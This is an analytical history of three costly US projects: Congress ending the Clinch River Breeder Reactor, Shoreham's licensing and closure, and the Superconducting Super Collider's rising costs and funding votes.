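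The reactor's cost estimate more than doubled between 1972 and 1974, when engineers replaced rough concepts with detailed designs. This was before Carter took office in 1977. Supporters blamed the increases on the federal government's indecision. Delay did add to the cost, and inflation probably accounts for much of the rise after 1974.

Opponents preferred a figure of $8.8 billion, which included operating costs and interest as well as construction. The Heritage Foundation compared it with the original $400 million estimate and reported a twentyfold increase, though construction estimates alone had risen about tenfold. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) found no reason to question the department's latest construction estimates, but noted that they left out the plutonium to fuel the plant. According to Sokolski, the department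 later estimated that acquiring the plutonium would cost between $143 million and $1.2 billion.

### Why Carter could not stop it

Carter thought the reactor was premature and outmoded, and he did not want to rush the country into an economy that ran on plutonium. In 1977 his administration proposed to hold back $31.8 million and reduce the project to design work. Senator Henry Jackson, who had defended the supersonic transport, asked the Comptroller General, who headed the GAO, whether the plan was legal.

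The Comptroller General's *Propriety of Energy Department's terminating the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1983) recounts the earlier reasoning for why the administration could not use construction money to curtail construction. Congress had authorized the government to build a breeder reactor but had not required it to. The government had since signed contracts, however, and a congressional committee had approved criteria that included completing and operating the plant. Those criteria were now as binding as the statute.

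Congress set aside another $80 million for the reactor in March 1978. Carter complained that he was "compelled to spend $15 million per month" on it, according to the American Presidency Project's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*. A president could ask Congress to end the program, but he had to keep building as long as Congress funded it. The GAO put total spending at $955 million by the end of the 1980 fiscal year.

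### How its supporters defended it

Cohen told Michaud that Clinch River's attraction was its pork-barrel spending, with subcontracts all over the country. Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Republican majority leader in the Senate from 1981, used the spread of spending to defend the reactor. He said in a September 1982 debate that most of the money had gone outside his state (circulated at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Anna Fotias, *Status of Appropriations and Authorization Legislation*, 1982). The reactor's declared supporters included the AFL-CIO, the US Chamber of Commerce and the NAACP.

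Sokolski writes that a majority of House members had received public works for their districts in exchange for their votes. This is difficult to check, and any such majority was gone by December 1982, when the House voted to delete the funding. One attempted trade is better documented. An Energy Daily article that Humphrey put into the Congressional Record reported that Representative Mervyn Dymally of California wanted $150 million of the work reserved for minority contractors. The Energy Department had offered $100 million, and the administration's strategists hoped to win votes from the Congressional Black Caucus. Dymally's aide pointed out that minority firms had so far received $1.6 million out of $1.6 billion.

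Majority leader Baker's personal popularity also mattered. Humphrey said on the day of the final vote that Clinch River would no longer be an issue without it. Senate margins were small enough that a few personal loyalties could decide the outcome, as the roll-call database Voteview and the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1981) show. The 1981 vote was on whether to halve the reactor's funding for the year, and the later votes were on whether to fund it at all.

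| Date | Chamber | For the reactor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Senate | 48 | 46 |
| September 29, 1982 | Senate | 49 | 48 |
| December 14, 1982 | House | 196 | 217 |
| December 16, 1982 | Senate | 49 | 48 |
| October 26, 1983 | Senate | 40 | 56 |

### Conservatives join the environmentalists

Environmental groups had fought the reactor for years, mainly because of the plutonium. Senator Gary Hart of Colorado warned that terrorists could make a crude bomb from 15 pounds of it, and the reactor's first load of fuel would have needed about five tons.

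Conservatives objected to the waste of money and to the government choosing an energy technology that private investors would not back. Sokolski traces their revolt to a conversation he had in 1981 with the research director of the Heritage Foundation, which still supported the reactor. He asked why the foundation wanted the country's most expensive public works project built in the home state of Howard Baker, whom it detested. The foundation changed sides, and other conservative groups followed. The magazine article *Perils of Clinch River* repeats a similar rumor, that conservatives wanted to punish Baker for pushing through the 1982 tax increase.

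Dislike of Baker may have contributed to the revolt but is very unlikely to have started it. House conservatives were already calling the reactor a boondoggle in May 1981, when the House Science and Technology Committee voted 22 to 18 against its funding, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor*. The foundation's change of position mainly gave other Republicans political cover to oppose the reactor. Humphrey used it that way in the Senate, along with Wall Street Journal editorials, and told fellow conservatives that "you do not have to support everything radioactive to be conservative."

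The two camps did not have to agree about nuclear power. Humphrey supported it, along with the government's separate breeder research program, which would continue without Clinch River. Cohen thought the demonstration plant had harmed that research by taking its money. Even an executive at Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer, quietly helped Sokolski because he feared that breeder subsidies would lead to the nationalization of his industry.

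### A rescue plan that cost more

After the December 1982 votes, the House and Senate compromised. Engineering and site preparation could continue, but the Energy Department could not start building permanent structures and had to look for private money.

The Department of Energy sent Congress a plan in August 1983 for financing the $2.5 billion still needed. Congress would provide $1.5 billion, and the utilities would provide the $175 million they still owed. Investors would buy $150 million in shares and lend $675 million. In 1990 the project would repay the loans, with interest, by issuing about $1.04 billion in 30-year bonds. The government would guarantee the bonds and pay for any overruns.

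The Congressional Budget Office compared the private financing plan with ordinary government funding. The plan would save the government $666 million up to 1990 but add $2.6 billion to the deficit over the next 30 years, mostly because investors would receive the income from selling electricity. After discounting later sums to reflect the cost of borrowing, the office found that the plan would cost the government $248 million more than ordinary funding. In effect, the government would borrow from investors who took almost no risk and pay them more than it paid its usual lenders. Shareholders could expect a return of about 37% a year after tax, largely from tax breaks.

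The office tested six variations, and the plan was cheaper in only one, where a government-financed plant had to sell its power at cost for five years and a privately financed one did not. Sokolski is therefore nearly right that the plan raised costs even under the most conservative assumptions. Senator James McClure of Idaho, who managed the case for the reactor, denied that the plan guaranteed a 37% return. He argued that Congress had asked for a smaller federal outlay, not for investors to share the risk.

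By the same calculations, completing and running the reactor with ordinary government funding would have cost the government about $1.1 billion in discounted terms, even after 30 years of electricity sales. The figure excludes money already spent and assumes that the plant would open on time, stay within budget and run at 65% of capacity. Finishing therefore made sense only if the engineering knowledge, or the insurance against a future uranium shortage, was worth that much. McClure thought it was. He pointed out that the government was spending more than half a billion dollars a year on fusion, which was much further from commercial use.

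The plan would also free the reactor's supporters from having to win a vote every year, because Congress would grant the whole $1.5 billion at once. McClure insisted that Congress would keep control, but Humphrey warned that senators were giving up their best chance to review the project.

### The last vote

On October 26, 1983, the Senate considered funding for the reactor as an amendment to a spending bill. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina argued that stopping would waste $5.3 billion, which included $1.5 billion spent on the reactor and $3.8 billion for 30 years of breeder research. Cancelling the plant would not, however, erase what the research had taught. Alan Simpson of Wyoming, a strong supporter of nuclear power, answered that the country had too many monuments to the logic of "Lord, we can't stop now!" The Senate passed Humphrey's motion to kill the amendment by 56 votes to 40.

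Sokolski writes that all of the "16 deciding votes" came from former supporters. Sixteen was the margin of victory, and probably far fewer senators changed sides. The opposition had gained only eight votes since December, and four of the 56 senators who voted against the reactor (Jeff Bingaman, Frank Lautenberg, Paul Trible and Pete Wilson) had not been in the Senate then. Roger Jepsen of Iowa, who did change sides, said he had voted for the reactor in 1982 to give the energy secretary time to find private money, and was now voting against it because the government would still be guaranteeing more than $1 billion.

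Jepsen and Simpson both gave the financing plan as a reason, which supports the view that the plan backfired. Sokolski also reports, based only on the memory of one unnamed Senate aide, that several members changed their votes after hearing about a government safety video in which concrete exploded on contact with liquid sodium.

Thirty-three Democrats and 23 Republicans voted to end the funding. Many conservatives, including Thurmond, Jesse Helms and Orrin Hatch, stayed with Baker. But the Senate had last divided 49 to 48, so even a partial revolt on the right was enough to end the funding.

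### What had been spent and what remained

GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) put the money spent at $1.66 billion and the cost to complete at $2.5 billion, so 40% of the total cost had already been spent. That share had risen only slightly in two years. GAO's 1981 figures imply that by autumn 1981 the project would have spent $1.15 billion and needed another $2.05 billion, a share of 36%. It then spent about $500 million more, while the remaining cost rose by nearly as much.

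Sokolski, who graphed this problem for the Senate, recalls that in every year from 1971 to 1983 the reactor was seven years and at least $2.1 billion from completion. The seven years roughly match the official forecasts, but the $2.1 billion cannot be right for 1971, when the estimate for the entire plant was well under $1 billion.

Shutting the project down would also cost money. The Heritage Foundation cited a House committee's estimate of less than $50 million, while Thurmond expected $300 million to $500 million. Even at Thurmond's figure, cancellation would save at least $2 billion. Humphrey said that a working breeder would need two more plants costing about $1 billion each, one to extract the plutonium and one to make the fuel.

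Congress ended Clinch River by providing no money for 1984, without passing a law that ordered its termination. The project's contracts allowed termination if funds ran short, and on December 1, 1983, the Comptroller General ruled that the Energy Department could use the roughly $47 million it still held to close the project. Manufacturers had already made more than 70% of the plant's hardware, but construction had not begun.

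## The Shoreham nuclear plant, finished and never used, 1965 to 1994

Shoreham was an 820-megawatt nuclear plant on the north shore of Long Island, built by the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a shareholder-owned utility that supplied most of the island's electricity. Because LILCO was paying for the plant, Congress could not stop it by refusing funds, as it could with the supersonic transport and the Clinch River reactor. LILCO announced the plant in 1965, spent $5.6 billion on it, and obtained a federal license to run it at full power in April 1989. By then, the company had already agreed to hand the plant to a New York State authority for one dollar. Workers finished decommissioning it in 1994.

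### From $75 million to $5.6 billion

LILCO planned Shoreham when Long Island's demand for electricity was growing by more than 10% a year. Most of the estimates below are from the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996), and the 1977 estimate is from News 12's *Power of the People*.

| Date of estimate | Size, in megawatts | Cost, in millions of dollars | Expected completion |
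|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 540 | 65 to 75 | 1973 |
| 1967 | 540 | 124 | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 | 217 | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820 | 560 | 1977 |
| 1977 | 820 | over 1,000 | 1980 |
| Final cost | 820 | 5,600 | completed 1985 |

The larger reactor accounts for little of the increase. LILCO raised the capacity by half in 1969 and did not change it again, but the cost rose to 26 times that year's estimate of $217 million. General inflation accounts for another small part, since consumer prices nearly tripled between 1969 and 1985, which would have raised the estimate to about $640 million.

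Interest accounted for $2 billion, or 36%, of the plant's total cost. LILCO could not recover the interest on unfinished work from its customers at the time, so it had to keep borrowing. Every year of delay made the plant more expensive, even if the design stayed the same. At 10% interest, $2 billion of unfinished plant would add $200 million a year.

LILCO blamed most of the delay and extra cost on federal regulation. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018), an article for the American Nuclear Society, summarizes the company's 1982 account. According to LILCO, new safety rules forced engineers to redesign parts that workers had already installed, and removing one part often disturbed nearby parts. The containment, the thick shell around the reactor, had gone up early, so workers had to fit later equipment into a crowded building. Because the requirements kept changing, LILCO could not get contractors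 to bid at fixed prices and had to pay their costs plus a fee.

In 1985 the New York Public Service Commission, which sets electricity rates, ruled that LILCO's mismanagement had added about $1.4 billion to the plant's cost and barred the company from charging customers for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry* called the penalty unprecedented. McCaffrey's *The Politics of Nuclear Power* discusses several problems at the site, including engineering that failed to support construction, LILCO's relationship with the contractor Stone and Webster, and labor productivity.

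These causes overlap because delays from late drawings and slow crews also added interest, so one cannot simply add the $1.4 billion to the $2 billion and blame regulation for the rest. But LILCO's claim that regulation caused most of the increase is plausible only if one also blames regulation for much of the interest.

The last technical setback came in 1983, when the backup diesel generators failed during a test. The crankshaft of one broke, and engineers found the same vibration problem in generators at other plants across the country.

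### The county's refusal

Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, supported the plant at first. In 1970 the county executive urged federal officials to license its construction immediately. Opinion changed after March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 15,000 people demonstrated at Shoreham that June.

The accident also changed the licensing rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Planning* (1980) required a utility to submit the emergency plans of the state and local governments around its plant along with its own, because a utility has no police force and cannot close roads or order people out of their homes. But the rule also made a federal license depend on officials who answered to local voters, giving them a possible veto over a plant already well under way.

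On February 17, 1983, the county legislature resolved by 15 votes to 1 that the county could not safely evacuate its residents after a serious accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the county government decided the same day not to take part in emergency planning outside the plant. Mario Cuomo, the new governor of New York, then ordered state officials not to approve any evacuation plan that LILCO sponsored. The only land route off Long Island runs west through New York City, and the objection, according to GAO's *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning*, was that local conditions made effective planning impossible.

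LILCO could answer that federal rules called for evacuation planning only within about ten miles of the reactor. Opponents expected people outside that zone to leave too and fill the roads, a problem known in the licensing hearings as the "shadow phenomenon".

LILCO wrote its own emergency plan, using its employees and contractors as traffic guides, drivers and road crews. It was the first applicant for a reactor license to take over this work after state and local governments refused to do it. Congress had allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider such plans since 1980, but LILCO's opponents argued that a private company had no legal authority to carry one out. According to the commission, LILCO replied that federal law overrode the state and local laws that barred it from doing so. LILCO also argued that in a real emergency the state and county would either carry out the plan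 themselves or deputize its staff to do it.

### Gravel trucks and radio stations

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) scheduled a test of the plan for February 13, 1986. The county tried to block it using a local law with criminal penalties, and the federal government went to court so that the test could go ahead.

LILCO's staff ordered a simulated evacuation at 10:24 that morning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988) gives a timeline of what followed. At 10:40 FEMA handed one of LILCO's coordinators a note saying that a loaded gravel truck and three cars were blocking a road. The coordinator sent someone to check before alerting colleagues, and left the three cars out of the message. The person in charge of the evacuation did not hear about the accident until 12:13, when FEMA reported it. LILCO sent one tow truck, which FEMA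 judged inadequate. The road crew reported the road clear at 1:30 p.m.

A second note, handed over at about 11:00, described an overturned fuel truck with a leaking tank. The coordinator's message did not mention the leak. A road crew reached the site three hours later.

A licensing board of three administrative judges heard 34 witnesses on the exercise. In February 1988 it ruled that the plan had "fundamental flaws" that barred a full-power license until LILCO corrected them. Most of the flaws concerned communication, including confusing and conflicting information for the public. The judges also thought the first road crews should have left sooner than 36 minutes after the evacuation order, but they did not consider this delay a fundamental flaw.

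In a 1996 article in the American Behavioral Scientist, the sociologists Clarke and Perrow drew on Shoreham to argue that organizations use plans as symbols, to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and others. Such plans are based on little or no experience and are often "wildly unrealistic", which in their view helps explain why organizations that run dangerous technologies learn so little. According to the essay *Nuclear power plant siting decisions*, they showed that the mistakes in LILCO's test were both normal and potentially deadly.

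Perrow was not neutral. *Charles Perrow CV* lists his consulting and testimony for the Suffolk County Legislature in 1986 to help it oppose the plant. The argument about learning also fits poorly with the results of a later LILCO exercise, in June 1988, in which FEMA found no deficiencies, though some areas still needed correction.

Clarke and Perrow make a stronger case about realism. An exercise can test whether staff pass on messages and send out tow trucks, but not what thousands of frightened drivers would do. The plan also depended on outsiders who could withdraw, as did the radio station that was supposed to lead the emergency broadcasts. LILCO replaced it with a Connecticut station. When that station's participation also became doubtful, LILCO turned to New York State's emergency network, led by a station in New York City.

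### How a licensed plant could still close

While LILCO was revising its plan, the federal government weakened the county's veto. A rule that took effect that December allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license a nearly complete plant without state or local participation if the utility's own plan provided reasonable assurance that it would protect the public (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1987).

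In judging such a plan, the commission would presume that state and local officials would do their best in a real emergency and would generally follow the utility's plan. Chief Judge Campbell of the federal appeals court in Boston described this "realism doctrine" in a 1988 ruling that upheld the rule. The Environmental Law Reporter (1989) explains that officials could rebut the presumption that they would follow the utility's plan by offering a timely and adequate alternative. This was little use to Suffolk County, which maintained that no adequate plan was possible.

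The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Concluding Initial Decision on Emergency Planning* (September 1988) removed the remaining obstacles that another licensing board had been considering. The boards had by then heard more than 200 witnesses over several hundred hearing days. The judges resolved most of the last disputes on their merits, including the one about radio stations. But they dismissed the state and county's challenge to the realism doctrine as a penalty for disobeying orders to disclose evidence. One of the three judges dissented in part.

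The commission granted the full-power license in April 1989 by a vote of 4 to 0. Shoreham was the first American plant to receive one on the basis of a utility's emergency plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The county's refusal to take part did not legally block the license, but it helped keep the finished plant idle for about four years, while LILCO's finances worsened and its opponents found another way to close the plant.

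A license allows a utility to run a reactor but does not require it to. The federal commission judges whether the reactor is safe enough, and the state controls what the utility can charge. LILCO was close to bankruptcy and badly needed higher rates.

Newsday, Long Island's main newspaper, also found that opposition to Shoreham rose from 43% of residents in 1981 to 74% in 1986. In September 1985, Hurricane Gloria knocked out power across the island, and LILCO took nearly two weeks to restore it everywhere. The Chernobyl reactor in the Soviet Union exploded the following April. Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate who later led the state authority that closed the plant, told the Long Island Press that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were the first two daggers and LILCO's response to the hurricane was the last.

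In July 1986 the state legislature created that authority, the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA). LIPA could close Shoreham and take over LILCO, by buying its shares or by compulsory purchase. In the spring of 1988 it offered $8.75 a share, then $10, then $12, and LILCO's directors refused all three. But in May LILCO reached a first settlement with the state to abandon the plant, and Cuomo told reporters, "We have gotten everything we wanted", according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*.

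The final agreement came in February 1989, weeks before the federal license. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *All Dressed Up and No Place to Glow* recalls that the New York Daily News compared the license to "throwing a bon voyage party for the Titanic" after it had hit the iceberg. The license still had some significance, because LILCO's shareholders could have rejected the agreement until they voted to approve it in June.

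The plant still had local defenders. The school district, which had an interest in the plant's property taxes, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1989 over LILCO's plans to remove the fuel and reduce the staff. It argued that these were the first steps toward decommissioning and that the commission had not considered their environmental effects. New York's courts upheld the settlement against a series of challenges, and the commission transferred the license to LIPA in February 1992.

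### Who paid

The right to keep charging customers for the plant mattered much more to LILCO than the one-dollar sale price. The settlement turned $4.2 billion of the construction cost into what LILCO called a "regulatory asset", a sum the state lets a utility collect through future bills. Customers would pay it off over 40 years. The New York State Comptroller gives the main amounts.

| Cost | Amount | Who bore it |
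|---|---|---|
| Construction cost due to mismanagement | $1.4 billion | Shareholders |
| Remaining construction cost | $4.2 billion | Customers |
| Decommissioning, closure and property costs | $965 million | Customers |
| Five years without dividends | about $1 billion, by LILCO's estimate | Shareholders |

LILCO also received rate increases meant to restore its finances. Rates rose by 5.4% in February 1989, by 5% that December and by 5% again a year later. Three more increases of about 4% followed, and by the end of 1993 the six increases had raised rates by about 31%. In 1994 Shoreham made up 32% of the average LILCO bill, which came to $424 for a household and $3,735 for a business. That summer LILCO's customers were paying the highest rates in the country, at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a national average of 9.3 cents.

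Tax deductions reduced the shareholders' loss. LILCO could deduct more than $780 million in connection with the $1.4 billion it could not charge to customers. At the federal corporate tax rate of 34%, the deduction would have been worth about $265 million. LILCO pointed out that it would have received a similar deduction for depreciation if the plant had operated.

Most of the burden on Long Islanders came from building Shoreham, not from closing it. In the law establishing LIPA, the legislature acknowledged that rates would probably rise to pay for the plant's construction even if it went into service. The $5.6 billion was a sunk cost by 1989, so the negotiators could only decide how to divide it. Many Long Islanders called the settlement a sweetheart deal.

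A public takeover of the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) by the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA) in 1988 might have divided the cost of Shoreham differently. A 1986 study estimated that LIPA could save customers about $3 billion over 15 years, mainly because a public authority can borrow more cheaply. LILCO's study found that rates would be about 6% higher under LIPA. Analysts for the Public Service Commission preferred the settlement with LILCO, warning that a takeover could involve years of litigation and might make LIPA liable for almost $1 billion in deferred taxes.

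LIPA took over LILCO's electricity system in 1998. Rates fell by 20% because LIPA did not pay the same taxes and could borrow more cheaply, according to the Long Island Press (2011). LIPA's customers also took on the Shoreham debt, so LILCO's shareholders and bondholders no longer risked losing that money. Suffolk residents paid an extra 2.5% on their bills because local authorities had overvalued the plant when they taxed it. *Crazy Facts About the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (LongIsland.com, 2020) described Shoreham as a debt that the island was "still paying off".

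### Why LILCO kept going

The experiments on escalation of commitment mostly tested individuals making a single choice. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, used Shoreham to study how an organization can persist with a failing project for 23 years. They found support for a temporal model of escalation, in which different pressures dominate at different stages. At first, the project looks profitable. When it starts to go badly, managers want to justify their earlier decisions and avoid losing face. Later, the project becomes so bound up with the organization and its outside supporters that it is hard to stop even when it no longer makes economic sense.

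LILCO's history broadly fits this sequence. The plant looked sensible in the 1960s, when demand was growing quickly and the estimated cost was $75 million. By the 1980s the investment was so large that writing it off could have bankrupted the company. But a single case cannot show how much each pressure mattered, and LILCO also had a financial reason to continue, independent of any psychological ones.

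Unlike most companies, a regulated utility can usually recover its investment from customers once a plant enters service, but it may recover much less if it abandons the plant. LILCO could hope to recover about $4.2 billion by opening Shoreham, and it risked losing most of that by abandoning it. Much of the money was therefore not yet sunk for the company, so continuing could be a reasonable gamble for LILCO even if it was a bad one for Long Island.

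LILCO was able to abandon Shoreham partly because a negotiated agreement with the state let it recover the $4.2 billion without opening the plant. Before the agreement, the company had needed to open the plant to survive. Ross and Staw used the case to develop a theory of how escalation ends.

LILCO took the same gamble on a smaller scale when it decided to test the reactor at low power in 1985. Even a test at 5% of capacity would make the fuel and parts of the plant radioactive, and so more expensive to dispose of. The managers went ahead because they thought a full license was probable and that more delay would only add to the cost. LILCO did get the license almost four years later, but the managers had misjudged how the state would act. Decommissioning cost $181.5 million, and LILCO and LIPA put the cost of disposing of the contaminated fuel at $115 million. The World Nuclear Association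 lists a first connection to the grid in August 1986, but Shoreham never entered commercial service.

### Was closing it a mistake?

Davis blames the closure on "uneducated fear and party line politics". He argues that the plant could have stabilized the region's electricity costs and would still have had decades left to run in 2018. Reactors once expected to last 40 years now often receive permission to run for 60. The journalist Gwyneth Cravens estimated that Shoreham would have prevented about three million tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year.

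Davis also repeats LILCO's complaint that opponents abused the construction hearings in the 1970s by calling a witness with false credentials and spending days reading newspaper articles aloud. This is one side's account, but it fits the opponents' own description of their strategy. Peter Maniscalco, one of the protesters, told the Long Island Press that their job was to keep the issue alive until LILCO did itself in.

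The economic case for opening the plant was strong. Nearly all of Shoreham's cost was already sunk, and closing it cost LILCO's customers another $965 million. That figure somewhat overstates the cost of the decision, because it included $418 million in property taxes and similar payments, and LILCO would have paid taxes on a working plant too. LILCO would also have had to decommission the plant eventually. But Long Island did not urgently need the electricity. When LIPA considered converting the plant to natural gas in 1992, LILCO and the State Energy Office both concluded that the island would need no new capacity until 2005. In the 1990s, Shoreham would mainly have saved fuel at existing power stations.

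The charge of party politics is weaker, because it is hard to square with the county legislature's 15 to 1 vote and the widespread opposition by 1986. In *Licensed to Kill?*, a history of the dispute, Joan Aron attributes the plant's failure to a loss of trust in both LILCO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. As *Nuclear power plant siting decisions* summarizes it, the public largely ignored the commission's findings and assumed the plant was unsafe. Even well-informed residents had reason to distrust LILCO's evacuation plan, since the company had overspent by billions and had left some of them without power for nearly two weeks.

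The best argument for closing Shoreham is that an accident, however unlikely, could have trapped many people on Long Island. The commission's experts rejected this argument after years of hearings, and the 1988 emergency exercise supports their judgment to some extent. If they were right, closing the plant was probably a costly mistake. Someone who thinks, like Clarke and Perrow, that such emergency plans rest mostly on hope could reasonably accept the loss.

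By April 1995, LIPA had sold only $873,000 worth of the plant's assets. It considered converting the plant to natural gas for $215 million and building a ferry terminal with service to Connecticut, but neither project went ahead. A small gas-fired power station opened on the site in 2002, and an undersea cable now connects the site to New Haven, Connecticut. In December 2024, LIPA approved a battery installation that will connect to the old plant's substation.

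## The Superconducting Super Collider, 1983 to 1993

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the US Department of Energy began building near Waxahachie, Texas, about 30 miles south of Dallas. Physicists began designing it in 1983, and President Reagan approved it in January 1987. In October 1993 Congress refused to pay for another year of construction, after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion. Senator Dale Bumpers, who had helped end the Clinch River reactor ten years earlier, led the collider's opponents in the Senate.

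About 10,000 superconducting magnets would have steered two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile oval tunnel. Where the beams crossed, protons would have collided at 40 trillion electron volts, about 20 times the energy of the most powerful accelerator at the time. Physicists hoped the collisions would produce the Higgs boson, a particle they had predicted to explain why other particles have mass.

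The project grew out of an earlier cancellation. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was building a smaller collider called Isabelle, but its magnets did not work properly, and CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, had meanwhile discovered the particles Isabelle's designers hoped to find. Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994) reports that Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, told the government's panel of particle physicists that if they recommended cancelling Isabelle, he would support a machine costing about ten times as much. The panel accepted unanimously.

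### From $4.4 billion to $11 billion

Victor Rezendes of the GAO reviewed the later cost estimates for a House subcommittee in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993). The earlier estimates come from Physics Today; *October 1993*, a history by the American Physical Society; and *Super Boondoggle* (Jeffreys, 1992), a Cato Institute paper against the project.

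| Date of estimate | Total cost, in billions of dollars | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | 4.4 | |
| 1987 | 5.3 | Detectors and future inflation included |
| 1989 | 5.9 | Less money from Congress than planned |
| January 1991 | 8.25 | Redesign, including wider magnets |
| June 1993 | over 11 | Omitted costs and a slower schedule |

The first increase, from $4.4 billion to $5.3 billion, mostly reflected a change in what the estimate covered, so $5.3 billion is the fairer starting point. From there, the estimate doubled to $11 billion.

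The most expensive technical change was to the magnets. In the original design, the protons passed through a four-centimeter opening in each magnet. Better calculations showed that too many protons would stray from the beam, so engineers widened the opening to five centimeters. Without such changes, the machine Reagan had approved could not have performed as promised. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* puts the cost of the redesign at about $2 billion.

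Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, proposed reducing the collider's energy from 40 trillion electron volts to 35 trillion, which would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly everyone else insisted on 40 trillion because they wanted to be sure of finding the Higgs boson, whose mass nobody knew. In 1990 an advisory panel unanimously agreed with them. Riordan (2016), a physicist and historian of the project, sees a political motive as well. CERN was planning the Large Hadron Collider, with an energy of 14 trillion electron volts. The closer the American machine came to that figure, the easier it was to ask why the United States didn't simply join the European project.

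The wider opening was probably the largest single item in the rise from $6 billion to $11 billion, but it accounts for only about two-fifths of the increase. *The Quest for Understanding* (2024), a proposal to revive the collider with newer magnets, names it as the main reason. Another $1.2 billion of the increase covered items the Energy Department had left out of its 1991 estimate, such as part of the detectors, the land and the department's own project office. The department told the GAO it had always left such items out of its accelerator estimates.

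President Clinton's first budget added at least another $1.6 billion to the collider's cost by spreading construction over three extra years. It requested $640 million for 1994 but planned for only $551 million to $591 million a year for the next three years. A large project has to pay its staff and overhead however slowly it builds. The collider's own laboratory calculated that under a permanent federal limit of $550 million a year, overhead and inflation would eventually consume most of the money, and the machine would never be finished. Clinch River had already spent years in a similar position.

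By the time Congress stopped the collider, the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $409 million, according to Physics Today. Workers had bored 14.5 miles of tunnel, dug 17 access shafts and put up about 200,000 square feet of buildings. They had also built magnet prototypes and parts of the smaller accelerators that would feed the main ring. About 18% of the $11 billion total cost had been spent, and finishing would have taken another $9 billion. Operating the machine would then have cost the government an estimated $380 million a year.

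In April 1992 the GAO told Congress that as investment in the collider grew, continued funding would become more likely, even if costs rose and other countries did not help to pay (*Federal Research*, 1992). The House voted to end the project two months later.

### Texas, Japan and the physicists

Twenty-five states proposed 43 sites for the collider. Congressional Quarterly, as quoted by Jeffreys, called support in Congress "nearly unanimous" in 1987 and 1988, when many members could still hope to win the site. Two days after the November 1988 election, the energy secretary announced that Texas had won, as Mervis reported in *Big Collisions Are In Store For The SSC*. Voters had just elected George Bush, an adopted Texan, president. The Energy Department cited the terrain and the thinly populated land as reasons for its choice, but politicians from the losing states talked of "a whiff of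 pork".

The House continued to support the collider for a time after the loss. In June 1989, more than seven months after the announcement, members rejected a cut to its funds by 330 votes to 93, according to Voteview. But once the cost began to climb, members outside Texas had little reason to defend the project. The laboratory advertised that it had placed about 20,000 orders worth nearly $800 million in 46 states, but the average order was only about $40,000. The big magnet contracts went to a few places, including a factory in Louisiana, the home state of Senator J. Bennett Johnston. Johnston chaired the subcommittee that wrote the collider's budget and was the project's strongest defender in Congress.

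The 1991 budget also depended on $1.7 billion from abroad. By the end of September 1992 the Energy Department had received about $15 million, mostly in labor and materials. The following January it told Congress that it could be confident of only $400 million. Texas had promised another $1 billion. If the collider cost $11 billion, federal taxpayers would have to pay about $9.6 billion, although Congress had limited the federal share to $5.6 billion.

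The U.S. government had made it hard for other countries to join. At a press conference in 1987, Energy Secretary John Herrington called the collider an American project under American leadership and said the United States would ask other countries for as much money as possible. The Department of Energy ruled out a site offered by New York that crossed the Canadian border. European governments were already committed to CERN.

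That left Japan, where American officials had been seeking support since 1984, often during disputes over car imports. Advisers suggested that Bush ask the Japanese government directly. He visited Tokyo in January 1992, fell ill at dinner with the prime minister, and did not make the request, according to Scientific American and Raddick, who covered a later panel discussion for APS News. Japan postponed its decision.

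Johnston thought Congress might have found the collider affordable if Japan and others had paid. But the full $1.7 billion in foreign contributions would have covered only about 15% of the final estimate. Foreign partners might have helped more by making it embarrassing for the United States to withdraw, as the Concorde treaty with France had for Britain.

American physicists were also divided. Particle physicists were a small part of the profession, and their colleagues in other fields feared that the collider would take their money. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solid materials, complained that the results of particle physics were almost completely irrelevant to real life and to the rest of science. James Krumhansl, president of the American Physical Society in 1989, told Representative Sherwood Boehlert of New York that the collider's value was "highly overrated". Boehlert,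 a Republican, said this conversation made him a vocal opponent, and he later led the House campaign against the collider with Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat. Supporters deepened the division by crediting particle physics with medical imaging. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a pioneer of the underlying technique, replied that it had come from small-scale science.

Few critics in Congress attacked the science. *Looking Back* (1993), an early assessment by the American Institute of Physics, records that Boehlert called the project good science that the country could not afford.

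### The votes

The figures below are from Voteview, APS and two 1993 articles in the American Institute of Physics' policy newsletter, *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* and *Back to the Precipice*.

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | House | 251 | 165 |
| July 10, 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 |
| June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 |
| August 3, 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 |
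| June 24, 1993 | House | 150 | 280 |
| September 30, 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 |
| October 19, 1993 | House | 143 | 282 |

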